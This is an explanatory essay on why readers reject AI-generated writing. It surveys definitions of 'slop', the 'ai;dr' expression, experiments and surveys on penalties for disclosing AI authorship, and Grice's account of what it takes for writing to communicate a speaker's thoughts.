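# Why readers object to AI-generated writing, and whether such text communicates anyone's thoughts

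## The complaint against machine-written articles

Generated text is text whose wording a language model mainly chose, whoever asked for it or published it. It became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and readers now meet it in newspapers, library e-books, bug reports and comments on each other's posts. Many stop reading as soon as they suspect that a text is generated. Some do so because the text is poor, but others reject articles even when they can find nothing wrong with them. That refusal needs more explaining, since learning where a paragraph came from does not make it less clear or accurate. Whether the refusal makes sense depends on what readers want from writing and on whether an article that a model worded can communicate anyone's thoughts.

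### From prompt to article

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Its makers train it on an enormous quantity of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on answers that people or automatic graders have scored, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. When a user types a prompt, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A 900-word article takes roughly a thousand rounds or more. The program fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the thesis, the examples or the tone.

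How much of the writing people leave to the model varies a great deal. A spelling corrector changes a few letters. In light editing, the model proposes some shorter sentences and the writer accepts or rejects each one. In rewriting, the model puts a finished draft into other words and is supposed to keep the same points. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes people who notice a real software fault and then put their report through a model, which buries the observation under confident guesses about its cause. He would rather have the command, the expected result, the actual result and the error message. His complaint appears in *40 posts tagged “slop”*, a running collection by the British programmer Simon Willison. The model does more when it drafts from detailed notes, writing the sentences from the person's claims and evidence. It does the most when the person types one line and receives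 a whole article.

Text becomes AI-generated at roughly the point where a model rewrites it, because the model is then choosing the words. In *What is AI slop?*, the education consultant Leon Furze describes polling LinkedIn users about AI-assisted writing. One of them asked whether using the grammar checker Grammarly counts, or a machine transcript of one's own speech. Neither makes a text AI-generated, because the words are still the writer's.

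A person can supply the ideas for an article even when a model supplies the wording. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, describes spending perhaps an hour getting a decent essay on the novel *Dune* from a prompt with two sentences of content. Those two sentences contained a real puzzle about how science fiction built on real science could age gracefully when the science may turn out to be false. Gwern concludes that good ideas are increasingly the bottleneck in writing. A short prompt therefore does not prove that the person contributed nothing, though it does limit how much they can have contributed through the prompt.

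In a hypothetical case near the far end of the scale, a developer looking for work gives a model a 40-word prompt, skims the 900-word article it returns, and posts it under their own name. This example will come up again.

### What counts as slop

Bad generated text is usually called "slop", but dictionaries differ on whether slop has to be made with AI. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines it as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in large amounts. The Cambridge Dictionary definition, quoted in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), says "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", which allows for slop made by people. From here on, "slop" means low-quality content produced in quantity with AI.

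Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, objected to how people share machine output, arguing that it is rude to pass it to others unreviewed. He defined slop as content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison, who uses language models heavily, said that not all AI content is slop, and later shortened the test to "unrequested and unreviewed".

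In March 2026, Willison shared a third definition from a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who was annoyed by a coworker who kept forwarding raw output from Google's Gemini. By this definition, something is slop if it takes more human effort to consume than it took to make.

The fourth comes from academics who think slop deserves study and some respect. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) names three typical features. The first is superficial competence, a polish that hides a lack of "underlying substance, craft, or communicative intent" (the last is roughly the aim of getting something across). The second is asymmetric effort, meaning that the thing took far less work than it would have taken without AI. The third is mass producibility. The paper treats these as family resemblances, features that most members of a category share, and denies that anyone will find an exact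 boundary around slop.

Two hypothetical articles show how the definitions differ. For one, an engineer who has spent a month repairing a database gives a model six pages of notes, checks every statement in its draft against the records, cuts a third of it and publishes the result. For the other, a reporter rewords a press release in twenty minutes without calling anyone.

| Definition | The engineer's generated article | The reporter's human article |
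|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster: low quality, usually in quantity, made with AI | Not slop; the quality is good | Not slop; a person wrote it |
| Willison: AI-generated, unrequested and unreviewed | Not slop; the engineer reviewed it | Not slop; a person wrote it |
| Neurotica: more effort to consume than to produce | Not slop; hours to make, minutes to read | Not slop; but slop if the reporter pastes the release unchanged |
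| Kommers and colleagues: three typical features | A weak match; it has substance and purpose, though AI saved some work | Outside the category, which covers only AI content |

Of the four definitions, only the effort definition never mentions AI, so it is the only one that can class human writing as slop. If it counts every reader's time, the reporter's piece, at three minutes for each of ten thousand readers, takes 500 hours to read, and nearly everything ever published is slop. The comparison therefore has to be between the writer and a single reader. Even then, a useful warning that takes thirty seconds to write and a minute to absorb counts as slop. One respondent to Furze's polls made the converse point that a writer can labour for days on something worthless. Because readers cannot see effort, Furze amends the definition to the effort a reader *believes* the text took. This fits how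 people use the word "slop", but it makes the engineer's article slop for any reader who guesses wrong about how it was produced.

Professional copy-editors largely agree on which passages are faulty, but not on which texts to call slop. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) gave three of them a mixture of human and generated news articles, along with short answers to search queries. Between 64 and 80 percent of the passages they highlighted as faulty overlapped, depending on the pair of editors. When asked whether a whole text was slop, they agreed about as often as chance would produce (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11). Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure that corrects for this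 was also low.

Kommers and colleagues also defend slop. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, especially for tastes too narrow to justify a human's work, and that critics have been wrong about cheap culture before. Their example is Clement Greenberg, who in 1939 dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell as kitsch, though both have since found admirers and museums. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* adds the example of Grub Street, the London district where hired writers turned out pamphlets and sensational stories in the early 1700s and where Samuel Johnson earned an early living, but it concedes that the cost of production has now fallen almost to zero. Another difference is that the developer's article is presented as one person's thinking about their trade. A picture of oneself walking on the moon satisfies the person who wanted it, and nobody takes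 it for a report, but a reader who came to the article for that person's thinking may not be satisfied by content that merely suits a taste.

The engineer's article is not slop by most of these definitions. Readers who reject generated text on principle still reject it, so slop cannot be all they object to.

### From "slop" to "ai;dr"

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste, then rubbish in general. In the 2010s, internet users applied it to lazy films and other culture, and after 2022 they applied it to the output of image generators. In May 2024, a poet and technologist who posts as deepfates remarked that the word was becoming for AI content what "spam" was for email, and Willison's post the next day helped spread the term. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025, and the American Dialect Society voted to do the same in January 2026. *2025 Word of the Year is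 “slop”* (Zimmer, 2026) reported that the word could by then stand without "AI" in front of it. On December 1, Oxford University Press announced that its word of the year for 2026 is "slopaganda", low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI (*Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, 2026).

The other expression, "ai;dr", is a refusal to read, adapted from the old internet dismissal "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). On September 4, 2024, a Mastodon user called holothuroid posted a mock technical standard that extended "tl;dr" to "pw;dr", for paywalls, and "ai;dr". Hugo (2026), in *Initialism*, found the post for the Dialect Society's mailing list. Little came of it for a year and a half. Then in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a long public letter, and a developer named David Minnigerode replied that it was tl;dr "But also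 kinda ai;dr", because of how some of the sentences sounded. O'Toole (2026), in *Initialism*, records a Bluesky post of February 11 urging everyone to adopt the phrase. Within days, a blog post with that title by a programmer known as Sid reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the press took up the phrase. Landymore, in *There's a Grim New Expression*, wrote that it had "moderate traction".

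*AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) usefully contrasts tl;dr, a judgement that a text takes too much time to read, with ai;dr, a judgement about its provenance, meaning who or what produced it, and how. Furze plausibly explains that ai;dr arrived late because a shorthand for refusing suspect text becomes useful only once people suspect it everywhere. He also worries about writers who feed a model their own research, throw away most of its suggestions and rewrite until the piece sounds like them. Readers refuse their work too, because none of that care is visible on the page.

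In *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, Alberto, a sharper critic of the expression, calls it a protest against "the absence of effort and intent". Alberto finds the instinct reasonable but expects it to misfire, because the people keenest to refuse generated text tend to have the least practice at recognising it. The essay ends with "To a degree you'd rather not know, I am AI", and points out that the reader has just read it. The trick is effective, but it shows only that a reader can miss a text's origin. The origin may still matter, as it does to someone who unknowingly buys a forged painting.

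### What the objectors object to

Someone who writes "ai;dr" may have any of several complaints in mind, and they call for different remedies.

Machine-written text is often bad. Shaib and colleagues collected copy-editors' judgements and found that the strongest predictors of the label "slop" were irrelevance, low information density and an ill-judged tone. Human prose has these faults too, and editing can remove them from both.

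Another complaint is that machine-written articles are false. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a machine-written summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. Willison notes that the paper had licensed the section from another publisher and that nobody at the paper's owner had reviewed it. The owner admitted that it had not reviewed such inserts in the past either, so the carelessness predated AI, though a human hack writer would have been less likely to invent the books. Publishers can fix this problem by checking the text, but that takes work.

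Suppose now that the developer's article reads well and contains no errors. Both complaints lapse, and a reader may still feel cheated.

One reason readers object to machine-written articles is that nobody seems to be behind them. Sid called writing "the most direct window into how someone thinks", but writing can't show thinking that did not happen. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" and found users rejecting even an image whose message they liked and asking for a human artist to redraw it. Complaints about non-human origin were a minority (35 coded instances, compared with 108 about visible defects such as fused bodies), and the discussions were mostly about pictures and video, so the count is weak evidence of how common the complaint is among readers of prose. But the study does show that people make this complaint separately from complaints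 about quality.

Some readers object that nobody worked on the text. This differs from the complaint that it expresses nobody's thoughts, though Sid combined the two in asking why anyone should read "something someone else couldn't be bothered to write". A friend can write a heartfelt note in a minute, and a ghostwriter can spend weeks on opinions that belong to no one in particular. In one of Furze's LinkedIn polls, 54 percent chose low effort as what makes slop bad, while inaccuracy and deception together drew 22 percent. The respondents were volunteers, mostly educators, and Furze deliberately left out "all of the above", so the figures rank the complaints for one audience but don't show how many people hold each.

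Readers may object to concealed AI use even when someone has taken care over the text. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. One comment was written as if by a man with a Hispanic wife and described her family's immigration history, all of it fictitious. The researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, so the comments should not have counted as slop under Willison's own definition. Willison still called the project "grade A slop" because it was "unrequested and undisclosed". Disclosure, which means telling readers that AI was used in producing a text, would answer the charge of concealment but not the previous two charges. The charge also applies to the developer, who posts under their own name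 without disclosing the use of AI.

The complaint about crowding out concerns the number of machine-written articles, not any single article. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, likened the generated security reports it received in 2025 to an attack that floods a server with requests. One of Furze's respondents said that a library is also full of books not worth reading, but it doesn't push them into anyone's feed. A reader might accept the developer's post as harmless and still object to a practice that puts a thousand like it ahead of every post a person wrote.

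A seventh objection is that companies built the models on writers' work without their consent. It concerns how the models were built and would apply equally to text nobody ever published, so the discussion here covers only the other six.

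## What experiments and surveys find about readers' objections

A reader who stops halfway through the developer's article may dislike the prose, or may dislike knowing that a model wrote it. Asking the reader doesn't settle which, because people who know where a text came from readily find faults to match. So psychologists give everyone the same text and vary what they say about its origin. With this article, they would tell a random half of the readers that the developer wrote it and the other half that ChatGPT did, then compare the ratings. Because the text is identical and the labels are assigned at random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the label.

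In a blind comparison, by contrast, readers see a human passage and a generated one without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. Someone who objects because nobody stands behind the article should give a lower rating to the copy credited to ChatGPT, but may well pick the generated passage in a blind test. A reader who just finds machine prose tiresome should reject the generated passage even in a blind test, and not care about the byline.

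### The same story under two bylines

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants in the United States. Each participant read a poem or a short piece of fiction, nearly always written by ChatGPT, and rated its quality, creativity or appeal. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the piece and told others that a poet or an earlier participant had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches. That is about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 4.7 out of 7, a much milder reaction than the disgust expressed by "ai;dr".

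The researchers spent most of the series trying to change the size of the penalty. They moved stories from the first person to the third, replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, and asked readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They had some readers first read an article about the emotional abilities of AI, and they gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. Two of these changes seemed to have an effect, but neither result held up when the researchers tested it again. Stories about aliens received a smaller penalty in one experiment, and humanising the AI made the penalty larger in another.

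Crediting the story to a person who had used AI as a tool did not help either. Readers marked it down about as much as one credited to AI alone. If the engineer who checked every statement in the model's draft adds only a one-line disclosure that mentions the AI but not the checking, readers seem to give no credit for that work.

To test whether the label lowers ratings only by alerting readers to flaws in ChatGPT's stories, the researchers showed 1,572 people five winning stories from the Writer's Digest competitions of 2018 to 2022. Appeal ratings fell by 0.39 points when the researchers credited an AI, and by the same amount when they credited a person working with one. People had presumably written all five stories without AI, so the drop cannot be a reaction to AI-generated prose.

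In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people rated the same human-written news article, and ratings were lower when a statement disclosed AI use. This extends the finding beyond poems and stories to writing that people read for information. With only one article, though, the experiment can't show how the penalty varies with subject or quality.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) appears to contradict these findings. Todasco and Cesare had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words and credited them to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. The 254 participants rated the stories on four questions, each on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.72 under Taylor's name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. None of these differences is statistically reliable.

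The studies disagree less than they seem to. With around 80 people per label, the 0.2-point gap between the Taylor and Claude labels has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points either way. That range includes both no penalty and a penalty of 0.3 points, about what Raj and colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare say their experiment was too small to detect effects of this size. It is therefore weak evidence against a penalty of that size, though it does count against a large one.

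The average conceals a division between people who like AI and people who dislike it. For each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of positive feeling about AI, willingness to recommend the story rose by 1.17 points when it was labelled as Claude's and by 0.39 when it was labelled as Taylor's. People who disliked AI preferred the story under Taylor's name, but enthusiasts showed no such preference. The researchers excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they could not identify the supposed author minutes after reading the byline, so the results describe only people who had noticed the label.

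### Why the label costs anything

According to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, readers who think an AI wrote a story rate it lower because they find it less authentic. The evidence comes from mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether a cause works through an intermediate step.

The researchers first estimate how much the label changes the intermediate belief, here that the story is authentic (*a*). They then estimate how much ratings rise or fall with that belief among readers who saw the same label (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the label's influence on ratings that appears to come from changing the belief. The remainder is the direct effect, and in a simple linear model the two add up to the total effect. When the direct effect is close to zero, researchers say that the belief mediates the penalty.

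Todasco and Cesare ran the same kind of analysis on effort, asking readers how long the author had spent writing and refining the story. The typical guess for the same 200 words was 148 minutes under Taylor's name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, whichever label they saw.

The analysis can find a substantial indirect loss through guessed time even when the AI label doesn't lower enjoyment overall. For *Firefly Summer*, enjoyment was about 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under Taylor's, and the indirect effect was a loss of 0.61, enough to explain the whole drop. For *The Endless Summer*, the indirect effect was a larger loss of 0.99 points, but participants enjoyed the story about 0.11 points more under Claude's name because the estimated direct effect was a gain of 1.11.

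Mediation analysis can count against an explanation, but it cannot establish that a surviving explanation is true. If readers' sense that AI threatens their identity drove the penalty, controlling for that feeling should shrink it. In two experiments by Raj and colleagues that measured the feeling, it did not account for the penalty. Other explanations are hard to confirm because only the labels were randomly assigned, not readers' judgments of whether a story was authentic or had taken hours to write. A reader may call a story authentic because they enjoyed it, or may be in a generous mood and rate everything highly. Either would produce the same correlations as a real influence of authenticity on enjoyment.

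In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, several factors could explain the penalty for AI authorship. Perceived effort, emotional response and authenticity were all candidates in three of the early experiments, and in one of these, controlling for effort turned the penalty into a bonus. Later experiments added the author's supposed understanding of human feelings and how much readers liked the author. The researchers settled on authenticity because it explained the penalty every time they measured it and because they thought it the most elegant explanation. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves open whether readers mind that nobody is behind the text or that nobody worked on it, since people who believe one will usually believe the other.

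Researchers could separate the two by also randomizing what readers are told about effort. Some readers would be told that the AI-credited story came from a single prompt, and others that a person had spent an afternoon directing and revising it. Todasco and Cesare recommend manipulating perceived effort directly, but the collaboration label failed in the work by Raj and colleagues, which suggests that a vague mention of human involvement would not be enough.

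### Thank-you letters and tutorials

Readers' objections to generated text depend on what kind of writing they think they are reading. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 Japanese participants to judge the supposed author instead of the text. They used 18 texts, three for each of six purposes: persuading, interacting with someone, reflecting on oneself, describing, exploring a question and imagining. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of them, and the researchers translated and lightly corrected them. Participants first read each text as a person's work and rated its author. They then saw anywhere from none to all of its sentences highlighted as generated or edited by AI, and rated the author again.

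The more AI use the screen showed, the lower participants rated the author on every measure, including trustworthiness and whether they wanted further contact. Ratings for trust, caring and likability fell most for writing meant for interaction (an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital). On a seven-point scale, ratings for these letters fell about half a point more per question on caring and likability, and a third of a point more on trust, than ratings for descriptive writing (an encyclopaedia entry, a news report on a disaster and a tutorial).

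Perceived competence showed the opposite pattern, with letter writers losing less of it than writers of descriptive pieces. The paper at one point describes AI use as boosting perceived competence for letters, but its estimates imply a smaller loss, not a gain. The pattern still makes sense. Few people doubt that a friend can write a thank-you note, so learning that the friend used AI makes them wonder whether the friend meant it. Readers of a tutorial about a machine rely on the author to know how it works, and AI use makes them doubt that the author does.

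Participants' explanations fit this reading. The researchers sorted 929 comments into themes. The most common complaint was lost credibility and expertise, with 144 comments, over half of them about descriptive or exploratory writing. Another 103 complained of missing effort, mostly when the screen attributed at least half the text to AI. Complaints about insincerity (71) and about AI being out of place (82) clustered around letters and persuasive texts, which included an apology. One participant doubted that apology after learning that AI was involved in a tenth of it. But 183 comments called the use of AI appropriate, two thirds of them about texts where AI accounted for less than half of the writing.

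The 132 comments about awkward style may not accurately explain the lower ratings. These participants blamed mechanical or unnatural phrasing, but they had read the same phrasing before they knew about the AI. Some may have noticed it only on a second look. Others probably criticized the prose because their belief about its source had changed, and a reader who writes "ai;dr" and then complains about the style could be doing the same.

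The participants also learned about the AI only after assuming the author was a person, so their disappointment may combine a dislike of AI with the feeling of having been misled. Someone who discovers that a friend's letter came from ChatGPT is in the same position, but a reader who sees an honest label at the top of the page is not.

Readers want AI use to be labelled. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people, each in the role of reader or writer, how necessary disclosure was in hypothetical cases. Readers thought it more necessary than writers did. People also thought it more necessary when the writer could not have produced the AI's contribution alone or had copied large amounts of the output. How hard the writer had worked made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that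 readers who object to concealed AI use are not just objecting to laziness.

When a writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. The developer with the 40-word prompt is this kind of writer. If the finding carries over to real cases, writers who let AI take the lead are the least inclined to disclose it, even though their readers most want to know.

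### When readers do not know who wrote it

Blind comparisons test whether readers find generated prose worse when they don't know its source. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, and three models, to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two groups, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated members of the public, then judged the excerpts in pairs, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. The MFA-trained readers included the writers themselves, who never judged their own work.

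In the first round, the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples. For the second, the researchers took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of ChatGPT on each one's complete works. The results for writing quality follow, converted from the paper's odds ratios where necessary.

| Readers | Chose the AI excerpt, prompted models | Chose the AI excerpt, fine-tuned model |
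|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA-trained readers | about 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | about 57% | 70% |

Trained readers rejected the prompted models' work by a wide margin, while the public slightly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' work, and by larger margins when asked which excerpt sounded more like the author (74 and 80 percent). Clichés explained part of the change. Before fine-tuning, trained readers liked an excerpt less the more machine-like a detection program rated it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that relationship. Afterwards it accounted for almost none. So at least some of the trained readers' dislike was of the text itself, and changing the text removed it. All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

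The contest favoured the machines in one respect. Imitating another writer's voice to a given outline takes skill with sentences, but doesn't let writers say anything of their own. The machine also competed against an MFA graduate imitating Rushdie, not Rushdie himself. General readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so their preference for the machine averages very different tastes. The experiment shows that generated prose can please careful readers for a page. A 900-word article about the developer's trade would also need to contain something the developer had noticed, which the experiment didn't test.

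Older experiments also found that a text and its label affect readers differently. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) quotes a study of poetry in which ratings fell when people believed that an AI had written a poem and rose when one actually had. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a similar result from before large language models, in which readers favoured news articles labelled as human-written, even where the computer-written ones had scored higher on credibility in a blind test. People who say they can't stand generated text are therefore often wrong about what they would enjoy, but they may still be right to object if they want more from a text than enjoyment.

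### What readers say and what they do

In surveys, people reject AI-made news by large margins. The newest survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the UK and the US. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12 percent of the survey's respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Yet 38 percent had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24 percent in 2025.

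The previous year's survey, in six countries, also found that 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. According to Reporterzy.info, comfort rose to 21 percent when a person oversaw the AI, to 43 percent when a journalist led and AI assisted, and to 62 percent when people did everything. The other figures should be compared with that 62 percent, because more than a third of respondents did not say they were comfortable even with news made only by people. AI therefore cannot explain all of the 88 percent who did not say they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

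The Pew Research Center found that 41 percent of US adults think AI-written articles are worse than human ones, 19 percent think they are better, and 20 percent see no difference, according to EMARKETER's *US adults fear AI will erode news quality and jobs, survey finds*. In February 2026, Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 13 percent of 5,119 adults get news from chatbots. The Decoder reports from another Reuters Institute survey that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide.

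Someone can consistently use ChatGPT for news every morning and still resent finding its prose under a journalist's name. They requested the chatbot's text and know what it is, and by Willison's test, only unrequested text can be slop. Many respondents also had little recent experience of labelled articles, since only 24 percent had noticed an AI label in the past week, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). Their answers may be based more on how they think newsrooms ought to work than on any article they have read.

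To measure behaviour, Abel and Johnson recruited 654 Americans in December 2024 to read a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed that Brown was the author, and the researchers told the other half that it was ChatGPT. The story broke off at a tense point, as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do for it. Their answers were binding. The researchers drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave that amount and read the ending.

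The label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But it made no detectable difference to how long people spent reading or how many minutes of work or how much money they offered. The two groups' average offers of money differed by a fifth of a cent. Even among the 36.6 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label hardly changed offers of money, though it lowered ratings by half a standard deviation.

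This is the best evidence that readers' dislike of generated text is partly something they say but don't act on, but it is weaker than it looks. In the same data, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower offers by about 1.3 cents. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the experiment could rule out only a drop of more than two or three cents. The offers are therefore equally compatible with no effect and with the modest effect that the ratings would predict. In a similar test by Raj and colleagues, 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The label made no difference there either, but it hadn't reliably lowered appeal ratings in that experiment.

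Participants may also have read the ChatGPT version less carefully. They were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line, even though they spent about as long on the page. Neither reading time nor the offers would show this difference.

Amazon reviews come closer to ordinary life, since nobody asked the reviewers about AI. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Only 4.4 percent of the reviews expressed this suspicion prominently. The share was 35.1 percent in the Generative AI category (13 of 37 reviews, all of them about three titles) and no more than 6 percent in any other. Suspicious reviewers complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation.

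Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult. One accused a book from 2018 of being mostly AI-generated, and another wrote that a book from 2019 read like something copied from ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022. Reviewers of two gardening titles had better grounds, pointing to an author who seemed not to exist or to pictures that looked machine-made. Readers can't reliably judge whether a book is AI-generated, but buyers who browse the reviews see the accusation whether or not it is true.

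Suspicion had no clear effect on how the books did. Those with at least one review voicing it had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, against 7.0 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most-accused title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, kept an average of 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, although half of its critical reviews in the sample accused it. But the comparison is seriously limited, because it included only bestsellers and would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the list. Dibia also describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, in which books with substantial amounts of detected AI text sold well and none disclosed it. Those sales are weak evidence of how buyers feel about AI text, because the buyers weren't told about it.

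None of this work observes people refusing to read a text because AI wrote it, which is what "ai;dr" describes. The experiments paid participants to read, and a person earning $2.50 for a survey has little reason to stop at the byline. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their findings may not extend to the decision to start a story labeled as AI-written, since their participants made their offers after reading half the story. A proper test would assign labels at random to articles in a feed that people browse for their own purposes, and count how many they open and finish.

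For now, the surveys are better evidence of what people think publishers owe them than of what they will read. In the rating studies, readers think less of a text when they learn that AI wrote it, usually by a little, even when the text is good. The behavioural results show that this lower opinion need not change what readers do when they are halfway through a story and only a few cents are at stake. People who say they value human writing more, but offer the same eighteen cents for the ending of an AI story, may be fooling themselves. They may also want to know how the story ends and still think that an essay under someone's name should contain that person's thoughts.

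## What it is for writing to communicate a thought

Readers have only the words on a page to work out what somebody thinks. The philosopher Paul Grice set out what a person must do to mean something by an utterance in *Meaning* (1957), and most people who debate whether machines communicate still start from his account or argue against it. Readers can test the vague complaint that nobody is behind an article against each of his conditions.

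### Grice's conditions

Grice distinguishes natural meaning from nonnatural meaning, which is the kind he sets out to explain. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning. They are a symptom, nobody means anything by them, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, they never meant measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full, have nonnatural meaning. The conductor meant that by them, or at least should have, and they still mean it when the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left.

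Grice thinks a sign clearly doesn't mean everything it tends to make people believe. Anyone who sees a man put on a tail coat may conclude that he is going to a dance, but the man hasn't told them so. "Jones is an athlete" may leave the impression that Jones is tall, but that isn't part of what the sentence means. A text can likewise leave its readers with many beliefs although nobody has told them anything.

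Grice builds his own account by adding conditions until they exclude everything that isn't communication. The first is that the speaker (anyone who talks, writes, draws or gestures) must intend to produce some effect in an audience, which for a plain statement is a belief. This condition isn't enough by itself. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to suspect that man, but has told the detective nothing, and the plan works only if the detective doesn't realize the handkerchief was planted.

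So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) changes the handkerchief story to show the difference. When the detective asks who the murderer could be, Ludo accuses Merel without speaking, by looking the detective in the eye, taking out a handkerchief that both of them know is Merel's, and throwing it theatrically on the ground.

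Openly intending someone to believe something is not always enough to mean it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He openly wants her to believe that John is dead, but she would believe it whatever she thought he wanted. Grice therefore adds that the speaker must intend the audience's recognition of his intention to help give them a reason for the belief. Suppose a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised a special grunt as a request to blush. His recognition would cause the blush without giving him a reason for it, and Grice denies that the grunt would mean anything.

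Grice's best illustration compares two ways of letting Mr. X know that Mr. Y has been too familiar with Mrs. X. If someone shows Mr. X a photograph of the scene, he will suspect his wife just as much as if he had found it lying in his room. If someone shows him a drawing of the scene, he learns about his wife only if he takes the person to be informing him rather than doodling or making art. Grice concludes that the person who showed the drawing meant something by it and that the person who showed the photograph did not.

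The verdict on the photograph is open to dispute. A friend who silently hands it to Mr. X seems to have told him something, even if the picture would have convinced him on its own. The dispute matters less for prose, because sentences are like drawings. Anyone can write "the update corrupted our billing records", whether or not any records were corrupted. Readers need some further reason to believe it, and ordinarily the reason is that someone who was there means it.

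Philosophers call an intention that meets all these conditions a communicative intention. It is an intention to affect an audience partly by having the audience recognise that very intention. People don't have to think one through before each sentence. Grice says that explicit plans of this sort are comparatively rare, and that we take people to mean what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise. A person's further aims, such as getting someone to act on the information they pass on, are not part of what they mean. So a developer who writes about databases in the hope of getting a job can still mean everything they write about them.

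Exam answers are a problem for the account, since the examiner already knows the answer and won't come to believe it by reading the candidate's work. A natural revision is to make the intended belief about the speaker, so that the candidate wants the examiner to believe that the candidate thinks the answer is correct. This also fits essays, which people often read to find out what the writer thinks, without expecting to agree.

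### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and assertion

In an example from Bonard, Adrien asks Pauline whether Joe brought any beer to the party, and she answers, "He forgot his wallet." The example separates three things that usually occur together.

*Sentence meaning* is what a sentence means in its language, whoever utters it. Here, the sentence means that some male person failed to bring his wallet. A stranger with a dictionary could work this out without knowing who "he" is or that anyone had asked about beer.

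*Speaker meaning* is what a person means by uttering a sentence on a particular occasion. Pauline means that Joe brought no beer, and she conveys this by mentioning the wallet. Adrien works this out by assuming that her answer is relevant to his question.

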